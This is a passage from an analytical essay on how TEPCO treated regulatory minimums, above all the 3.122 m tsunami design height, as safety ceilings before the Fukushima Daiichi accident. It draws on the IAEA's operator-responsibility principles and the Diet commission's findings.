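# Regulatory minimums treated as safety ceilings at TEPCO before Fukushima

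## The Fukushima Daiichi accident and who regulated the plant

The Fukushima Daiichi accident began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and then a tsunami cut off power to a six-reactor nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. Fuel melted in three reactors, and the accident reached Level 7, the highest on the international scale. The government had licensed the plant, owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), to withstand a tsunami about 3 m high. In 2008 TEPCO staff calculated that a wave of 15.7 m could flood the site, and the company responded by asking an engineering society to study the question. No rule clearly required it to do more, and how much that should count in its favour is still disputed.

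Most of the evidence comes from four inquiries. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission with power to obtain documents, which interviewed 1,167 people and published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). The cabinet's separate Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations interviewed 772 people and summarized its results in the *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012). TEPCO examined itself in its *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets the reference standards for nuclear safety, drew on about 180 experts from 42 countries for *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015). Its volume on safety assessment is the fullest technical account, but the report does not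 address legal blame.

### The accident

The earthquake struck at 14:46, when Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and Units 4 to 6 were down for periodic inspection. The running reactors shut down automatically at once. This stopped the chain reaction, but fuel keeps producing heat long after shutdown and needs water moving over it, which usually takes electricity. The shaking had cut every supply from the grid, and a reserve line from the neighbouring utility could not feed Unit 1 because the sockets did not match. The plant's diesel generators started automatically and carried the load for most of an hour.

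The tsunami peaked at about 15:37, when the water rose to about 14 m above the local reference level. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was at 10 m, and the seawater pumps were on a lower shelf at 4 m. The water wrecked the pumps, the diesel generators and the switchgear that distributes current through the plant. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost direct current, which powers the gauges and control systems, so the staff had to manage the reactors with limited information. Unit 3 kept its direct current until before dawn on 13 March. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived, and Units 5 and 6 escaped core damage.

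The three cores failed over the next three days. According to TEPCO's computer analysis, fuel damage at Unit 1 began at about 18:50 on the first evening. Officials had asked the prime minister at 17:42 to declare a nuclear emergency, and the prime minister did so at 19:03. Hydrogen blew the Unit 1 building apart the next afternoon. At Unit 3, the operators stopped the last working injection system at 02:42 on 13 March and got no more water in until 09:25. The core began to fail about an hour later. The cabinet's Investigation Committee faulted them for this because staff at the sister plant, Fukushima Daini, had checked that a replacement water supply worked before switching over. The committee took into account that Daini still had outside power but did not accept this as an excuse. Unit 2's core failed on the evening of 14 March. Early the next morning, its containment gave way, and hydrogen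 that had flowed back from Unit 3 exploded in the Unit 4 building.

The Diet commission counted about 150,000 people who left their homes. It estimated that the accident had contaminated up to 1,800 square kilometres of Fukushima Prefecture to levels giving a dose of 5 millisieverts a year or more. The earthquake and tsunami themselves killed more than 15,000 people across the region, according to GreenFacts' *Consequences of the Fukushima nuclear accident* (2016), a summary of the IAEA's findings.

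The inquiries disagree about whether the earthquake damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. The Diet commission thought a small coolant leak was possible because workers had seen water on the fourth floor of the reactor building and nobody had heard the unit's relief valve open. It also doubted that the tsunami had arrived early enough to explain the loss of one of Unit 1's generators. The IAEA disagreed, because plant records show that the generators failed immediately after the seawater pumps. Part of its case rests on a progress report by TEPCO, which had an interest in the answer, and nobody could inspect the equipment that would settle the matter. Even by the Diet commission's account, the flood knocked out most of the plant's emergency power.

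### A design height from one tide gauge

Engineers build a nuclear plant to a design basis, the largest event the plant must withstand. An accident beyond the design basis that can damage the reactor core is called a severe accident. The design basis for tsunamis at Fukushima Daiichi was 3.122 m above the Onahama Port datum (O.P. +3.122 m), the zero point for all heights at the plant.

In May 1960, a magnitude 9.5 earthquake off Chile sent a tsunami across the Pacific, and the tide gauge at Onahama, about 50 km south of the future plant, recorded its height. When TEPCO applied for a construction permit in July 1966, it treated this as the largest past tsunami and used the recorded height as the design height, as it confirmed in its own reassessment.

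Reliance on historical records was normal practice in the 1960s. The IAEA criticised TEPCO's design height because it included no margin beyond those records, whereas engineers elsewhere added one, for example by enlarging the worst known earthquake and moving it to the nearest point to the site. The Japanese records also went back only a few hundred years, while the events that matter to a reactor recur over roughly 10,000 years. Further north, in Iwate and Miyagi, tsunamis had left marks up to 38 m high. This was partly because V-shaped inlets there amplify waves, while the Fukushima shore is straight. But the catalogues also contained no large earthquake in the stretch of ocean trench directly off Fukushima, and the planners in effect took this to mean that the site was safe.

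The natural ground stood 30 to 35 m high. TEPCO dug away more than 20 m of it so that the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 could stand at O.P. +10 m. Its reasons included firm rock for the foundations and easier access for shipping, but the IAEA judged that the main one was probably the cost of pumping cooling water uphill for decades. With a wave of 3.122 m, the buildings had nearly 7 m to spare, but the seawater pumps had less than 0.9 m.

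This kind of error is more dangerous with floods than with earthquakes. At Unit 2 the sideways shaking reached 550 gal (a unit of acceleration), a quarter more than the 438 gal of TEPCO's revised design value, yet the IAEA found that it did no serious harm to safety, because Japanese engineers had built large reserves of strength into the structures. By contrast, a flood does nothing while it stays below ground level, but a little above that the water runs into the rooms that hold the electrical equipment. Nuclear engineers call this abrupt change a cliff edge. The standard answer is defence in depth, which means several independent layers of protection, so that one failure does not cause harm. Against a tsunami, the layers might be high ground, watertight doors and a spare generator uphill. At Fukushima Daiichi nearly everything depended on the water staying below the ground level of the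 site.

### What the permit certified

The prime minister issued the permit for Unit 1 on 1 December 1966. A safety review committee of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, the government's nuclear body at the time, had examined TEPCO's application in five expert groups, covering the reactor, the environment, earthquakes, plant performance, and accidents and disasters. The reviewers worked from their own guides and a draft of the American design criteria. The industry ministry then approved the construction plan and inspected the plant before startup. The government approved the later units as amendments to the same permit.

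By granting the permit, the government accepted that the design TEPCO described in 1966 was adequate by that year's knowledge and guides, but it did not commit to reviewing the design later. The permit had no expiry date, and nobody required TEPCO to keep an up-to-date safety report on the plant. From 2003 operators had to carry out a safety review every ten years, but the review excluded the design and external hazards, and operators did not have to submit the results. So O.P. +3.122 m was still the licensed design height in March 2011, even though TEPCO had raised its own estimate more than once. On 7 February 2011, about a month before the tsunami, the regulator cleared Unit 1 to run for another ten years. It based that decision on how the unit's components had aged and did not consider the hazard from the sea.

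Japan could have existing plants reassessed against newer guidelines through a process called a backcheck, which the operator carried out. After revising the seismic guideline in 2006, the regulator asked every operator to do one, including a lower-priority review of tsunami risk. Unlike a backfit, a backcheck did not oblige the operator to rebuild to the new standard, and the regulator had no legal basis for ordering a backfit on matters that the permit already covered. TEPCO submitted partial reports on earthquake safety in 2008 and 2009. The Diet commission found that TEPCO then moved its deadline for the rest from June 2009 to January 2016 by internal decision. The regulator did not stop the delay.

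### Who wrote, approved and enforced the rules

Six organisations had a hand in the system as it stood from 2003 until the government replaced it in 2012.

| Body | What it was | Its part in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| TEPCO | The operator, or licensee: the company with the licence to run the plant | Proposed the design, estimated the hazards, carried out the reassessments |
| METI | The economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power | Its minister granted licences and issued binding technical standards |
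| NISA | The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, the regulator, inside METI | Reviewed applications, inspected plants, drafted standards for the minister, endorsed private ones |
| JNES | A technical support body for NISA, with about 400 staff | Carried out part of the inspections and safety analysis |
| NSC | The Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body in the Cabinet Office | Wrote the safety guides and checked NISA's reviews a second time |
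| FEPC | The Federation of Electric Power Companies, the utilities' lobbying body | Had no official role; negotiated with the regulators for the operators |

Formally, the rules had four tiers: laws, ministerial orders, NSC guides, and standards from professional societies. The top two tiers were mostly administrative. The technical content was in the guides, which everyone treated as binding although they legally were not, and in the societies' standards, which gained official weight once NISA endorsed them. NISA had no power to issue binding regulations. Its officials changed jobs every two or three years, so it struggled to keep people who knew the subject. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, wrote in his foreword to its report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* that it was not always clear where authority lay.

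In 2007 an IAEA review team called NISA effectively independent of the part of METI that promoted nuclear energy, but asked for clearer legislation. After the accident the IAEA concluded that NISA had always lacked legal independence. NISA was still a regulator, because under the IAEA's safety glossary (IAEA, 2022) legal authority from the state makes a body a regulator, and independence is a separate requirement. The Diet commission went further than the IAEA and described regulatory capture, in which a regulator acts in the interest of the industry it oversees.

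The official tiers of regulation contained almost nothing on tsunamis. The 1990 version of the NSC's design guide told operators to take tsunamis into account but prescribed no method. The 2006 guideline required plants to survive a tsunami that might strike "very scarcely" during their operating life, without specifying how rare that was or how to work out the height. A committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, with the utilities involved, had filled this gap in 2002 with a calculation method (the JSCE method), which NISA accepted. The standard TEPCO followed was therefore only partly set by its regulator. Two minimums were in force, the 3.122 m in the permit and whatever figure the JSCE method produced.

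### Minimum and ceiling

A regulatory minimum is the least that a regulator requires or accepts. It becomes a safety ceiling when an organisation treats it as all it needs to do.

The charge that TEPCO treated regulatory minimums as ceilings depends on what the company knew beyond the rule, and when it knew it. Suppose two drivers have tyres just above the legal minimum tread depth, and both hear that the mountain road ahead has iced over. One fits new tyres, and the other sets off on the old ones because they are legal. Neither has broken the law, but the second driver has treated the minimum as a ceiling. Without the warning, driving on legal tyres would be ordinary compliance.

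TEPCO met rules, relied on them and helped to shape them. Its pumps and buildings stood above the 3.122 m in its permit. It relied on the JSCE method when other evidence pointed to a higher wave, and later admitted that it had depended on the civil engineers' society instead of judging for itself. It also belonged to an industry that helped to shape the method, through what the Diet commission called improper involvement by the power companies.

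The distinction affects how strong the defence "we followed the standard" is. Meeting a rule is not a fault in itself, and relying on one can be reasonable when the people who wrote it are independent and know more than the company does. Even then, under the nuclear principle of prime responsibility, the operator is primarily responsible for safety and cannot delegate that duty. The defence is much weaker when the company's own industry helped write the standard.

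## The principle that the operator has prime responsibility for safety

By 2011 governments had long agreed that a nuclear plant's operator has prime responsibility for its safety. The standard statement is the first of ten principles in the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles*, which the agency's Board of Governors approved in September 2006. Eight other international bodies, including the World Health Organization, co-sponsored the text. Principle 1 assigns prime responsibility to the person or organisation in charge of whatever creates the radiation risk, which at Fukushima Daiichi was TEPCO.

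### What the operator must do

Paragraph 3.3 of the IAEA's explanation of Principle 1 gives prime responsibility for safety to whoever is responsible for the facility. Paragraph 3.4 introduces the licensee, which can be an organisation or an individual, but a footnote adds that an operator without an authorisation still has the responsibility. The duty therefore comes from running something dangerous, not from holding a licence, so it can extend beyond the licence's terms. This matters when a company points to its licence to defend its conduct.

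Under paragraph 3.5, the licensee keeps the prime responsibility for safety for the whole life of the plant and cannot delegate it. Designers, manufacturers and contractors have responsibilities of their own, but these do not relieve the licensee of its own. An operator can hire a consultant to calculate a tsunami height, or ask an engineering society to study the question, as TEPCO did in 2008, but it is still responsible for the plant as it stands while it waits for the answer.

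Under paragraph 3.6, the operator must build and maintain the competence it needs, train and inform its people, and have procedures that keep the plant safe under all conditions. It must also verify that the design is appropriate and the equipment good enough, and control its radioactive material and waste. It therefore cannot treat its design as settled because an official once approved it, or excuse ignorance of seismology as outside its field. Under Principle 3, on leadership and management, operators also repeat the safety assessment as necessary to take account of new standards and scientific developments.

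The same paragraph ends with the condition that licensees fulfil these responsibilities in accordance with the requirements that the regulator has established or approved. The more natural reading is that an operator must do at least what the regulator requires while it carries out a wider duty. The condition is still the best textual support for an operator in TEPCO's position, because a company's lawyer could read it to mean that an operator fulfils its whole duty by meeting the requirements. But that reading would leave the footnote on unauthorised operators with little purpose, and it would clash with the IAEA's position under Principle 6 that legal limits are insufficient by themselves.

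### The regulator's duty does not reduce the operator's

Principle 2 requires an effective legal framework with an independent regulator. Governments must pass the necessary laws, set up the regulator, and manage risks that no company is responsible for, such as lost or abandoned radioactive sources. The regulator needs legal authority, technical competence, staff, money, and enough independence to resist pressure from the licensee or anyone else. It must also inform and consult people who live nearby. The IAEA added in paragraph 3.10 that prime responsibility still rests with the licensee.

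The operator has prime but not sole responsibility for safety. Its duty overlaps with the regulator's, so either may catch a danger the other misses. NISA had weak powers and lacked legal independence, and so fell well short of paragraph 3.10. Nothing in the IAEA's text suggests that this reduces TEPCO's share of the responsibility. An operator that knows its regulator is weak has more reason to check its own work, because nobody else is likely to catch its mistakes. Critics object that regulators, too, can use the principle as an excuse, and Japan's experience partly supports them.

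The IAEA's principles did not legally bind TEPCO. They bind the agency, and states when they run projects with its help. Otherwise, states choose whether to adopt them. The IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2010) also left each state to decide how the agency's standards apply to plants built to earlier standards, such as Fukushima Daiichi.

Treaty law is firmer. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in Vienna on 17 June 1994, and Japan is a party to it. Article 9, in the Centre for International Law's unofficial text, *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), requires each state to ensure that the licence holder has prime responsibility for a plant's safety, and to take appropriate steps so that the licence holder meets it. This obligation falls on Japan, not directly on TEPCO. The preamble places responsibility for nuclear safety on the state with jurisdiction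 over the plant. The most likely way to reconcile this with Article 9 is that the state answers to other states for having a working system, while the operator answers for its plant within that system.

Several other articles are relevant to an old plant with an old tsunami estimate. States must ensure that safety assessments continue throughout a plant's life and take account of significant new safety information (Article 14), and that procedures exist for re-evaluating the site (Article 17). For plants that already existed when the treaty came into force, Article 6 requires states to ensure that all reasonably practicable improvements are made urgently where the treaty makes them necessary, and to plan a shutdown if a plant cannot reach the required level. Enforcement is weak. Governments report to one another at review meetings no more than three years apart, and the parties themselves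 called the treaty an "incentive" convention.

### Why a limit is not a target

In Principles 5 and 6, the IAEA used two ideas from radiation protection to explain how far the operator's duty extends beyond the rules. A limit is a level of dose or risk that no individual may exceed. Optimisation means reducing the risk further, until the plant is as safe as the operator can reasonably make it without unduly limiting its use. Engineers call this keeping risks "as low as reasonably achievable".

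An invented example shows why both the dose limit and optimisation are necessary. A repair job would give a worker 18 units of radiation, and the limit is 20. A lead screen that takes an hour to set up would cut the dose to 5. The job is legal without the screen, but optimisation requires it because it prevents a lot of exposure for little effort. In another case, the cheapest way to reduce the total dose across the workforce might be to send the same fast, experienced worker into the hot area every time. Optimisation alone might favour this, but the limit forbids it once that worker's dose would exceed 20 units.

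In paragraph 3.25, the IAEA warned that optimisation does not guarantee that no individual bears an unacceptable risk. Paragraph 3.26 describes limits as "a legal upper bound of acceptability", insufficient to ensure the best protection achievable, so operators have to add optimisation to them. Article 15 of the Convention also combines limits with optimisation for radiation doses while a plant is operating.

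Optimisation requires the operator to assess the risks beforehand, including the risks from accidents, and to reassess them periodically. The operator weighs how many people might receive a dose, how likely that is and how large the doses would be, together with economic, social and environmental factors. The effort should match the size of the risk and how readily the operator can control it. Optimisation therefore does not require unlimited spending, and a company can decide against a safety measure and still meet the principle if it has weighed the measure first.

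### From doses to wave heights

Paragraph 3.26 is about dose limits and risk limits. The design height for a tsunami is neither, so it is debatable whether the paragraph's reasoning applies to it.

Unlike radiation protection, flood protection has a cliff edge. IAEA standards assume that any radiation dose carries some risk, so every reduction helps a little. But a 6 m wall and a 7 m wall may both be useless against a 14 m wave, and an engineer could conclude that meeting the design height is enough and that going slightly above it gains nothing.

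But nobody knows in advance which wave will come, so the aim is to reduce the chance of a flood. Suppose a wave higher than the legal design height has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any one year. Over 40 years of operation, the chance of at least one such wave is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4 per cent. Protection up to the height with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of being exceeded would cut this to about 0.4 per cent. If a flood would cause harm *L*, the extra protection reduces the expected harm by about 0.035 × *L*, and optimisation means comparing that reduction with the cost. When *L* is the harm from several melted reactor cores, the comparison can justify spending a great deal. Measured this way, risk falls as protection increases, much as radiation risk falls with dose, and the IAEA's paragraphs on optimisation explicitly cover accident risks.

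A second difference between dose limits and design heights strengthens the case for looking beyond the rule. A dose limit is a decision about how much exposure is acceptable, so a worker who stays under it has not exceeded that amount. A design height is an estimate of how high a tsunami can reach, and if the estimate is too low, a plant can meet the rule exactly and still flood. Japan also had no risk limit for tsunamis in the IAEA's sense, because the 2006 guideline gave no figure for how rare a wave the plants had to survive.

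An operator can fairly argue that a design basis has to stop somewhere and that a good estimating method already includes a margin. Optimisation does not oblige anyone to build for every conceivable wave, or specify a height or a deadline. But watertight doors or a spare generator uphill would normally cost less than a sea wall, and they help against waves of many heights. Principle 8 supports such measures, since it requires all practical efforts to prevent and mitigate accidents, mainly through defence in depth. The reasoning in paragraph 3.26 therefore applies here too, provided that the operator is trying to reduce the risk of losing control of the reactors and not just making a wall higher.

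### Why the operator

The IAEA stated Principle 1 without arguing for it. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. The operator knows its plant best.
2. The operator controls the plant.
3. The operator profits from the plant, so it is fair that it should carry the burden of making it safe.
4. Rules lag behind knowledge, so somebody has to act on dangers that the rules do not yet cover.

If all four hold, the operator is the party that both can and should act on what the rules miss.

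TEPCO knew how low its seawater pumps stood and where its generators and switchgear were, so it was in the best position to work out what a flood would do. Seismologists in universities and government knew more about earthquake sources than a power company did, and a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, said in July 2002 that a tsunami source off Fukushima could not be ruled out. The premise that the operator knows most is therefore true of the damage a hazard would do, but only partly true of the hazard itself. An operator can still obtain outside knowledge and combine it with its own, as TEPCO did in 2008. From then on, it had both an estimate of the wave's height and detailed knowledge of what lay in its path.

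The strongest premise for the principle is that the operator controls the plant. Only TEPCO could move a generator or fit a watertight door at Fukushima Daiichi, and NISA lacked the power to order a backfit. A large change may need official permission, but operators applied for permission when they wanted to make one. In July 1999 TEPCO obtained a licence amendment to load mixed uranium and plutonium fuel into Unit 3, according to the Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (2010), prepared under the Convention six months before the accident. An operator's control does not extend beyond the site, however. Evacuation, for instance, depends on local and national authorities.

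A company that profits by imposing a risk on its neighbours ought to pay to reduce it. But the company also bears the cost of each safety measure and loses income whenever the plant is shut, so it has a motive to regard a danger as unproven. Its profit is a reason to make it responsible for safety but gives no confidence that it will fulfil that duty, which is a good reason to have a regulator as well. The argument for the operator's responsibility could also do without profit. The public benefited too, since nuclear plants generated about 29 per cent of Japan's electricity in the year to March 2010, and the IAEA applied its principles to licensees that are branches of government and may make no profit.

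Rules lag behind knowledge, as the design height in TEPCO's permit shows, since it still came from a 1960 tide-gauge reading. It is harder to decide what counts as knowledge. Scientists disagree, some alarming hypotheses turn out to be wrong, and an operator that rebuilt its plant after each of them would never finish. A rule at least settles when a hypothesis becomes a requirement. However, the IAEA's paragraphs on optimisation require operators to take account of uncertainties in knowledge when they assess risk. This suggests that doubt about a hypothesis lowers its weight in the assessment but does not justify leaving it out until the doubt has gone. If there is a one in five chance that the seismologists are right about a wave that would destroy the plant, the operator has ample reason to act.

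Even a quick regulator needs time to write a rule, and the operator controls the running plant in the meantime. The argument for giving the operator prime responsibility rests mostly on this combination of regulatory lag and operator control. The lag alone would not be enough, since a government could also update its rules faster.

### Legal liability and self-regulation

Prime responsibility is easy to confuse with liability for damage, which states deal with in separate compensation treaties, chiefly the Vienna and Paris conventions. A further treaty, reproduced in the UK Government's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025), supplements them to increase the money available. Liability begins when somebody suffers damage. Under the Vienna and Paris conventions the operator must then pay whether or not it was at fault, though an insurer can cover the bill. Prime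 responsibility applies for as long as the plant exists, and the operator cannot transfer it to an insurer. An operator could neglect this responsibility for 40 years without an accident and owe no compensation, or do everything reasonable and still owe a great deal after an accident.

The IAEA also wanted an external check on operators, so the principle does not amount to self-regulation, in which an industry writes its own rules and checks its own compliance. Under Principle 3, nobody may build or start up a facility until they have shown the regulator that the safety measures are adequate, and operators of long-running plants must show this again at each reassessment. Industry bodies can help an operator carry out its duty, but the duty still belongs to the company that runs the plant. In April 2005, for example, the Japanese nuclear industry set up the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute,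 which reviewed members' plants with the help of an American counterpart.

### The warning from Three Mile Island

The warning that companies may mistake compliance for safety long predates the Fukushima accident. In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. President Carter appointed a commission chaired by John Kemeny, which reported that October. The commission recommended strict standards from a new regulator, but it added that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety". It therefore wanted the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence as well, a position the IAEA later shared.

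According to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, an article on the commission's report, the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, trained its control-room staff in line with federal rules. The commission found those rules "shallow" and "inadequate for responding to the accident", so the staff were unprepared even though the company had followed them. Kemeny's warning applies even to an operator that doesn't know its rule is too weak, but TEPCO had its own calculation of a much higher wave.

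Japanese utilities heard a similar warning at home. After a pipe ruptured at the Mihama nuclear plant in August 2004, the NSC held discussions with the top managers of the power companies and their main contractors, and published a summary in June 2005. According to the Government of Japan, the NSC wanted regulators and licensees to keep improving safety together rather than settle for formally meeting existing standards.

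### What Japanese law required before 2011

When the Government of Japan explained to the other parties to the Convention how it carried out Article 9, it described the licensee as the primary party in safety examinations, inspections and penalties. If a plant did not meet the technical standards, or its operation broke the rules, the economy minister could order the licensee to run it differently or take safety measures. A licensee that disobeyed could lose its permission or face a suspension of up to a year. The law also penalised installing a reactor without permission and departing from the Operational Safety Program, the plant's safety rulebook, which the minister had to approve.

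Each of these sanctions depends on a breach of a rule, an approved programme or an order. An operator that kept to its permit, followed its programme and received no order could not be sanctioned, whatever its engineers had calculated. The government was in effect citing the penalties for disobedience as evidence that operators met their responsibility, which comes close to treating responsibility and compliance as the same thing.

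After a scandal over falsified data, the ministry extended the rules slightly in December 2007, amending its ordinance so that every Operational Safety Program had to include a system for fostering safety culture. NISA's inspectors worked from a guideline with 14 items, including a questioning attitude and a willingness to learn, habits that would lead a company to look beyond the standard. But an inspector could judge these habits satisfactory at a plant whose assumed tsunami height was decades out of date.

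Licensees became legally responsible for safety measures that incorporate the latest knowledge only after the accident, when the Reactor Regulation Act was revised, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *National Report of Japan for 6th Review Meeting* (2013). When TEPCO's staff estimated a tsunami height of 15.7 m in 2008, the company's duty to act on the estimate came from the principles of its profession, and none of the penalties that the government had described to its treaty partners applied if it failed to do so.

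## What the Diet commission found about TEPCO and the tsunami standard

The law provided no penalty, so the first judgements on TEPCO's conduct came from the inquiries, and the Diet commission's was the harshest. Its full Japanese-language report, *Report of the Tokyo Electric Power Fukushima Nuclear Accident Investigation Commission* (2012), concluded that TEPCO's management neither took nor aimed for any safety measures beyond those the regulators required. It also questioned whether such a company was fit to run nuclear plants. The conclusion about safety measures is too strong if taken literally, because TEPCO had voluntarily adopted some measures against severe accidents. The commission had better evidence for it on tsunamis.

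### An inquiry independent of the ministries

The law creating the commission took effect on 30 October 2011, after both houses of the Diet passed it unanimously. On 8 December the presiding officers appointed nine members and a chair, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. The members included a seismologist, a former chief prosecutor, a science journalist and a business leader who had been evacuated from Okuma, where the plant stands, and was living in temporary housing. This was the first independent commission the Diet had created, and its independence from the ministries mattered because METI and NISA were among the bodies it was investigating.

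The commission's members had about six months. According to the full report, they used their legal power to demand documents 13 times. One demand went to NISA, which had failed to answer several ordinary requests for evidence of its dealings with the operators. The commission could also ask the Diet to use parliament's own investigative power, but never needed to because every witness it wanted cooperated. It spent more than 900 hours on hearings and interviews. Its total of 1,167 interviewees counts anyone interviewed twice as two people.

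All 19 formal sessions were open to the public, and the commission streamed all but the first in Japanese and English. It called 38 witnesses, including TEPCO's chairman, its former president, the head of the NSC and the former head of NISA. It did not consider whether Japan should keep nuclear power, and high radiation prevented it from examining the damaged reactors.

### What TEPCO and NISA both knew

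The Diet commission found that from 2006 TEPCO and NISA both knew Fukushima Daiichi could lose all electrical power if a tsunami rose above the site's ground level. It found that they also knew a tsunami higher than the JSCE method's estimate could cause the seawater pumps to fail and damage the reactor cores. These findings concern the effects of such tsunamis, not how likely they were.

In its full report, the commission also found that TEPCO and NISA had recognised, through a study group and other contacts, that they had no basis for treating a wave above ground level as sufficiently improbable. This weakens the defence that such a wave was too rare to plan for, although it does not show that one was likely.

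NISA knew that TEPCO was delaying its response but gave no specific order. It did give oral instructions about reviewing the tsunami assumptions, and the commission's full report describes TEPCO's failure to share those instructions within the company. NISA conducted its review behind closed doors and kept no records, so outsiders could not learn how exposed the plant was. The lack of records also limits what anyone can now establish about how firm NISA's instructions were.

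Some of TEPCO's knowledge of the tsunami risk may not have reached its top executives. Sakae Muto, the company's vice-president at the time of the accident, testified on 14 March 2012 that the operator has primary responsibility for nuclear power. But he said he had not known of a tsunami estimate made in 2002, although staff closer to the work had recognised the risk. The commission doubted that safety information was passed on properly within the company. If Muto's account is right, it partly excuses him but counts against TEPCO, whose duty as operator included getting such information to the people who could act on it.

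### Who wrote the method and who accepted it

The Tsunami Evaluation Subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers developed the method and published it in February 2002 as *Tsunami Assessment Technology for Nuclear Power Plants* (Japan Society of Civil Engineers, 2002). According to the preface, the subcommittee's parent body had always worked on building nuclear plants safely and efficiently. Its earlier projects included plants underground or on artificial islands, because new sites were hard to find. It took up tsunamis and related hazards after a tsunami off Hokkaido in 1993 and the Kobe earthquake of 1995.

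NISA then used the method as the standard without checking whether it was valid. In its English summary, the commission accused the power companies of "improper involvement", but in the full Japanese report it described an opaque procedure in which the power industry was deeply involved. Deep involvement is easier to establish than impropriety because the membership list is enough to show it.

The society's president, Kenji Sakata, replied to press criticism on 10 May 2011 in *On the Report "Tsunami Assessment Technology for Nuclear Power Plants"* (2011). He accepted that many members of the subcommittee came from power companies, but said they were safety specialists who took part to give a practitioner's view. He complained that the critics had counted members and ignored the report's content. He argued that the report left no room for private interests because it set out objectively how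 to move from an exhaustive survey of past tsunamis to a design height.

Sakata was right that a method's origin does not make it wrong. But he counted the choice of tsunami sources among the objective steps. That choice needs judgement, especially for a stretch of sea floor with no recorded tsunami, and an operator has a financial interest in the result. His defence also does not excuse NISA. Even if every utility engineer on the subcommittee acted with complete integrity, NISA adopted their work unchecked, so TEPCO could not assume that anyone independent had verified the number it relied on.

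The NSC's guides were also a weak guarantee, even though they had government backing. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the NSC, acknowledged to the Diet commission that the guides were defective and apologised. He also indicated that they were written so that plants could be built.

### Probability used both ways

The Diet commission thought TEPCO used probability inconsistently. TEPCO justified doing nothing by citing an estimate that large tsunamis were infrequent, which the commission believed had come from an unfair process. But when others proposed a probabilistic safety assessment for tsunamis, TEPCO objected that the technique was too uncertain and put off considering countermeasures.

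An engineer could defend both positions, because the calculations are different. The annual chance that a tsunami damages a reactor core is

*P(wave above ground level) × P(core damage, given such a wave)*

TEPCO was relying on the first factor. A full assessment also needs the second, which means estimating how pumps, switchgear and people perform in a flood, so it is reasonable to call a full assessment less mature. But by 2006 TEPCO and NISA knew that a wave above ground level could cut off all power. Unless the staff could restore power in time, the second factor was close to 1, so uncertainty about its exact value was a poor reason to wait. The important uncertainty was in the first factor, which TEPCO treated as settled.

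Under the commission's rule, management must deal with any dangerous natural event whose possibility it cannot rule out, even when science cannot predict it in detail. The English summary describes such an event as having "an undeniable probability", which sounds like a much higher threshold. The commission tied the rule to the operator's prime responsibility for safety. Once new findings pointed to a tsunami above the old assumption, TEPCO should have moved quickly to protect the plant. Instead it spent time trying to make the science more certain, for example by surveying sediments, and lobbied against stricter criteria.

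The commission objected to TEPCO delaying protection until it had the results of sediment surveys. These surveys are good science, since old sand layers can show how far past waves reached, but TEPCO could have done them while it worked on protection.

### The backcheck deadline

The backcheck should have brought the tsunami question before NISA. According to the full report, the final submission was due to cover hazards beyond the design assumptions, including tsunamis. TEPCO itself had given notice of the original date, June 2009, but internally moved it to January 2016, a delay of six years and seven months.

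TEPCO had reason to delay the backcheck because its interim calculations had shown that the plant needed many seismic reinforcements to meet the 2006 guideline. By March 2011 it had not started any of them on Units 1 to 3. The interim report for Unit 5 covered the reactor building and only seven of the many other installations important to safety. NISA accepted the report, and tolerated the delay in checking the rest because it treated the backcheck as voluntary for the operator. Muto confirmed to the commission that much of the plant's equipment and piping had not been checked for earthquake safety when the earthquake struck.

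The commission found that the operators had also helped prepare the revised guideline behind the backcheck before the NSC debated it in public, and it cited the weakening of the revision as an example of regulatory capture. The operators had steadily refused any backfit, often through FEPC, and existing plants got a backcheck instead. According to the commission, regulators and operators both started from the premise that no existing reactor would stop, then looked for a presentable compromise.

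TEPCO's failure to finish its review on time certainly removed the next scheduled occasion on which it would have had to defend its tsunami height to the regulator. The commission wrote that TEPCO "effectively invited the accident" by finishing late, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A review completed in June 2009 would have left 21 months before the tsunami, perhaps enough for watertight doors or a generator on higher ground, but probably too little for a large sea wall. NISA might also have accepted another height calculated with the JSCE method.

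### What counted as a risk

The Diet commission also looked at how TEPCO's management discussed risk. The company held meetings on the risks to nuclear power and listed natural disasters among them, because they might damage public trust in the company or force reactors to run less. Management also worried that new safety requirements would weaken its position in lawsuits. The lists never included the risk of a severe accident. TEPCO explained that the central risk meetings did not record this risk because its nuclear division handled safety.

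Many companies leave technical safety to the people who understand it, so the explanation is plausible, though incomplete. But this arrangement meant that directors in those meetings treated tsunami risk as a commercial problem. According to the full report, when researchers presented new findings on tsunamis, TEPCO took them to mean that the possible effect on its business had grown, not that a flood had become more likely.

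The difference affects what a company does next. Suppose a seismologist presents evidence that doubles the estimated chance of a wave large enough to flood the plant. If the listed risk is a flood, the natural response is to protect the generators. If the listed risk is a forced shutdown or a lost court case, disputing the evidence or delaying a new rule will reduce it just as well, and may cost less. Managers could conscientiously reduce the listed risk this way and still leave the plant as exposed to flooding as before.

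Financial pressure had a similar effect. The nuclear business had become less profitable, and management made cutting costs and running the reactors for more of the year its main aims. It told staff that safety came first, but the commission found that these aims conflicted with safety in practice. As an example, it cited the plant's piping diagrams, which TEPCO had left incomplete for years. During the accident, the gaps slowed workers trying to vent gas from a reactor containment.

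### Did TEPCO defer to its regulator?

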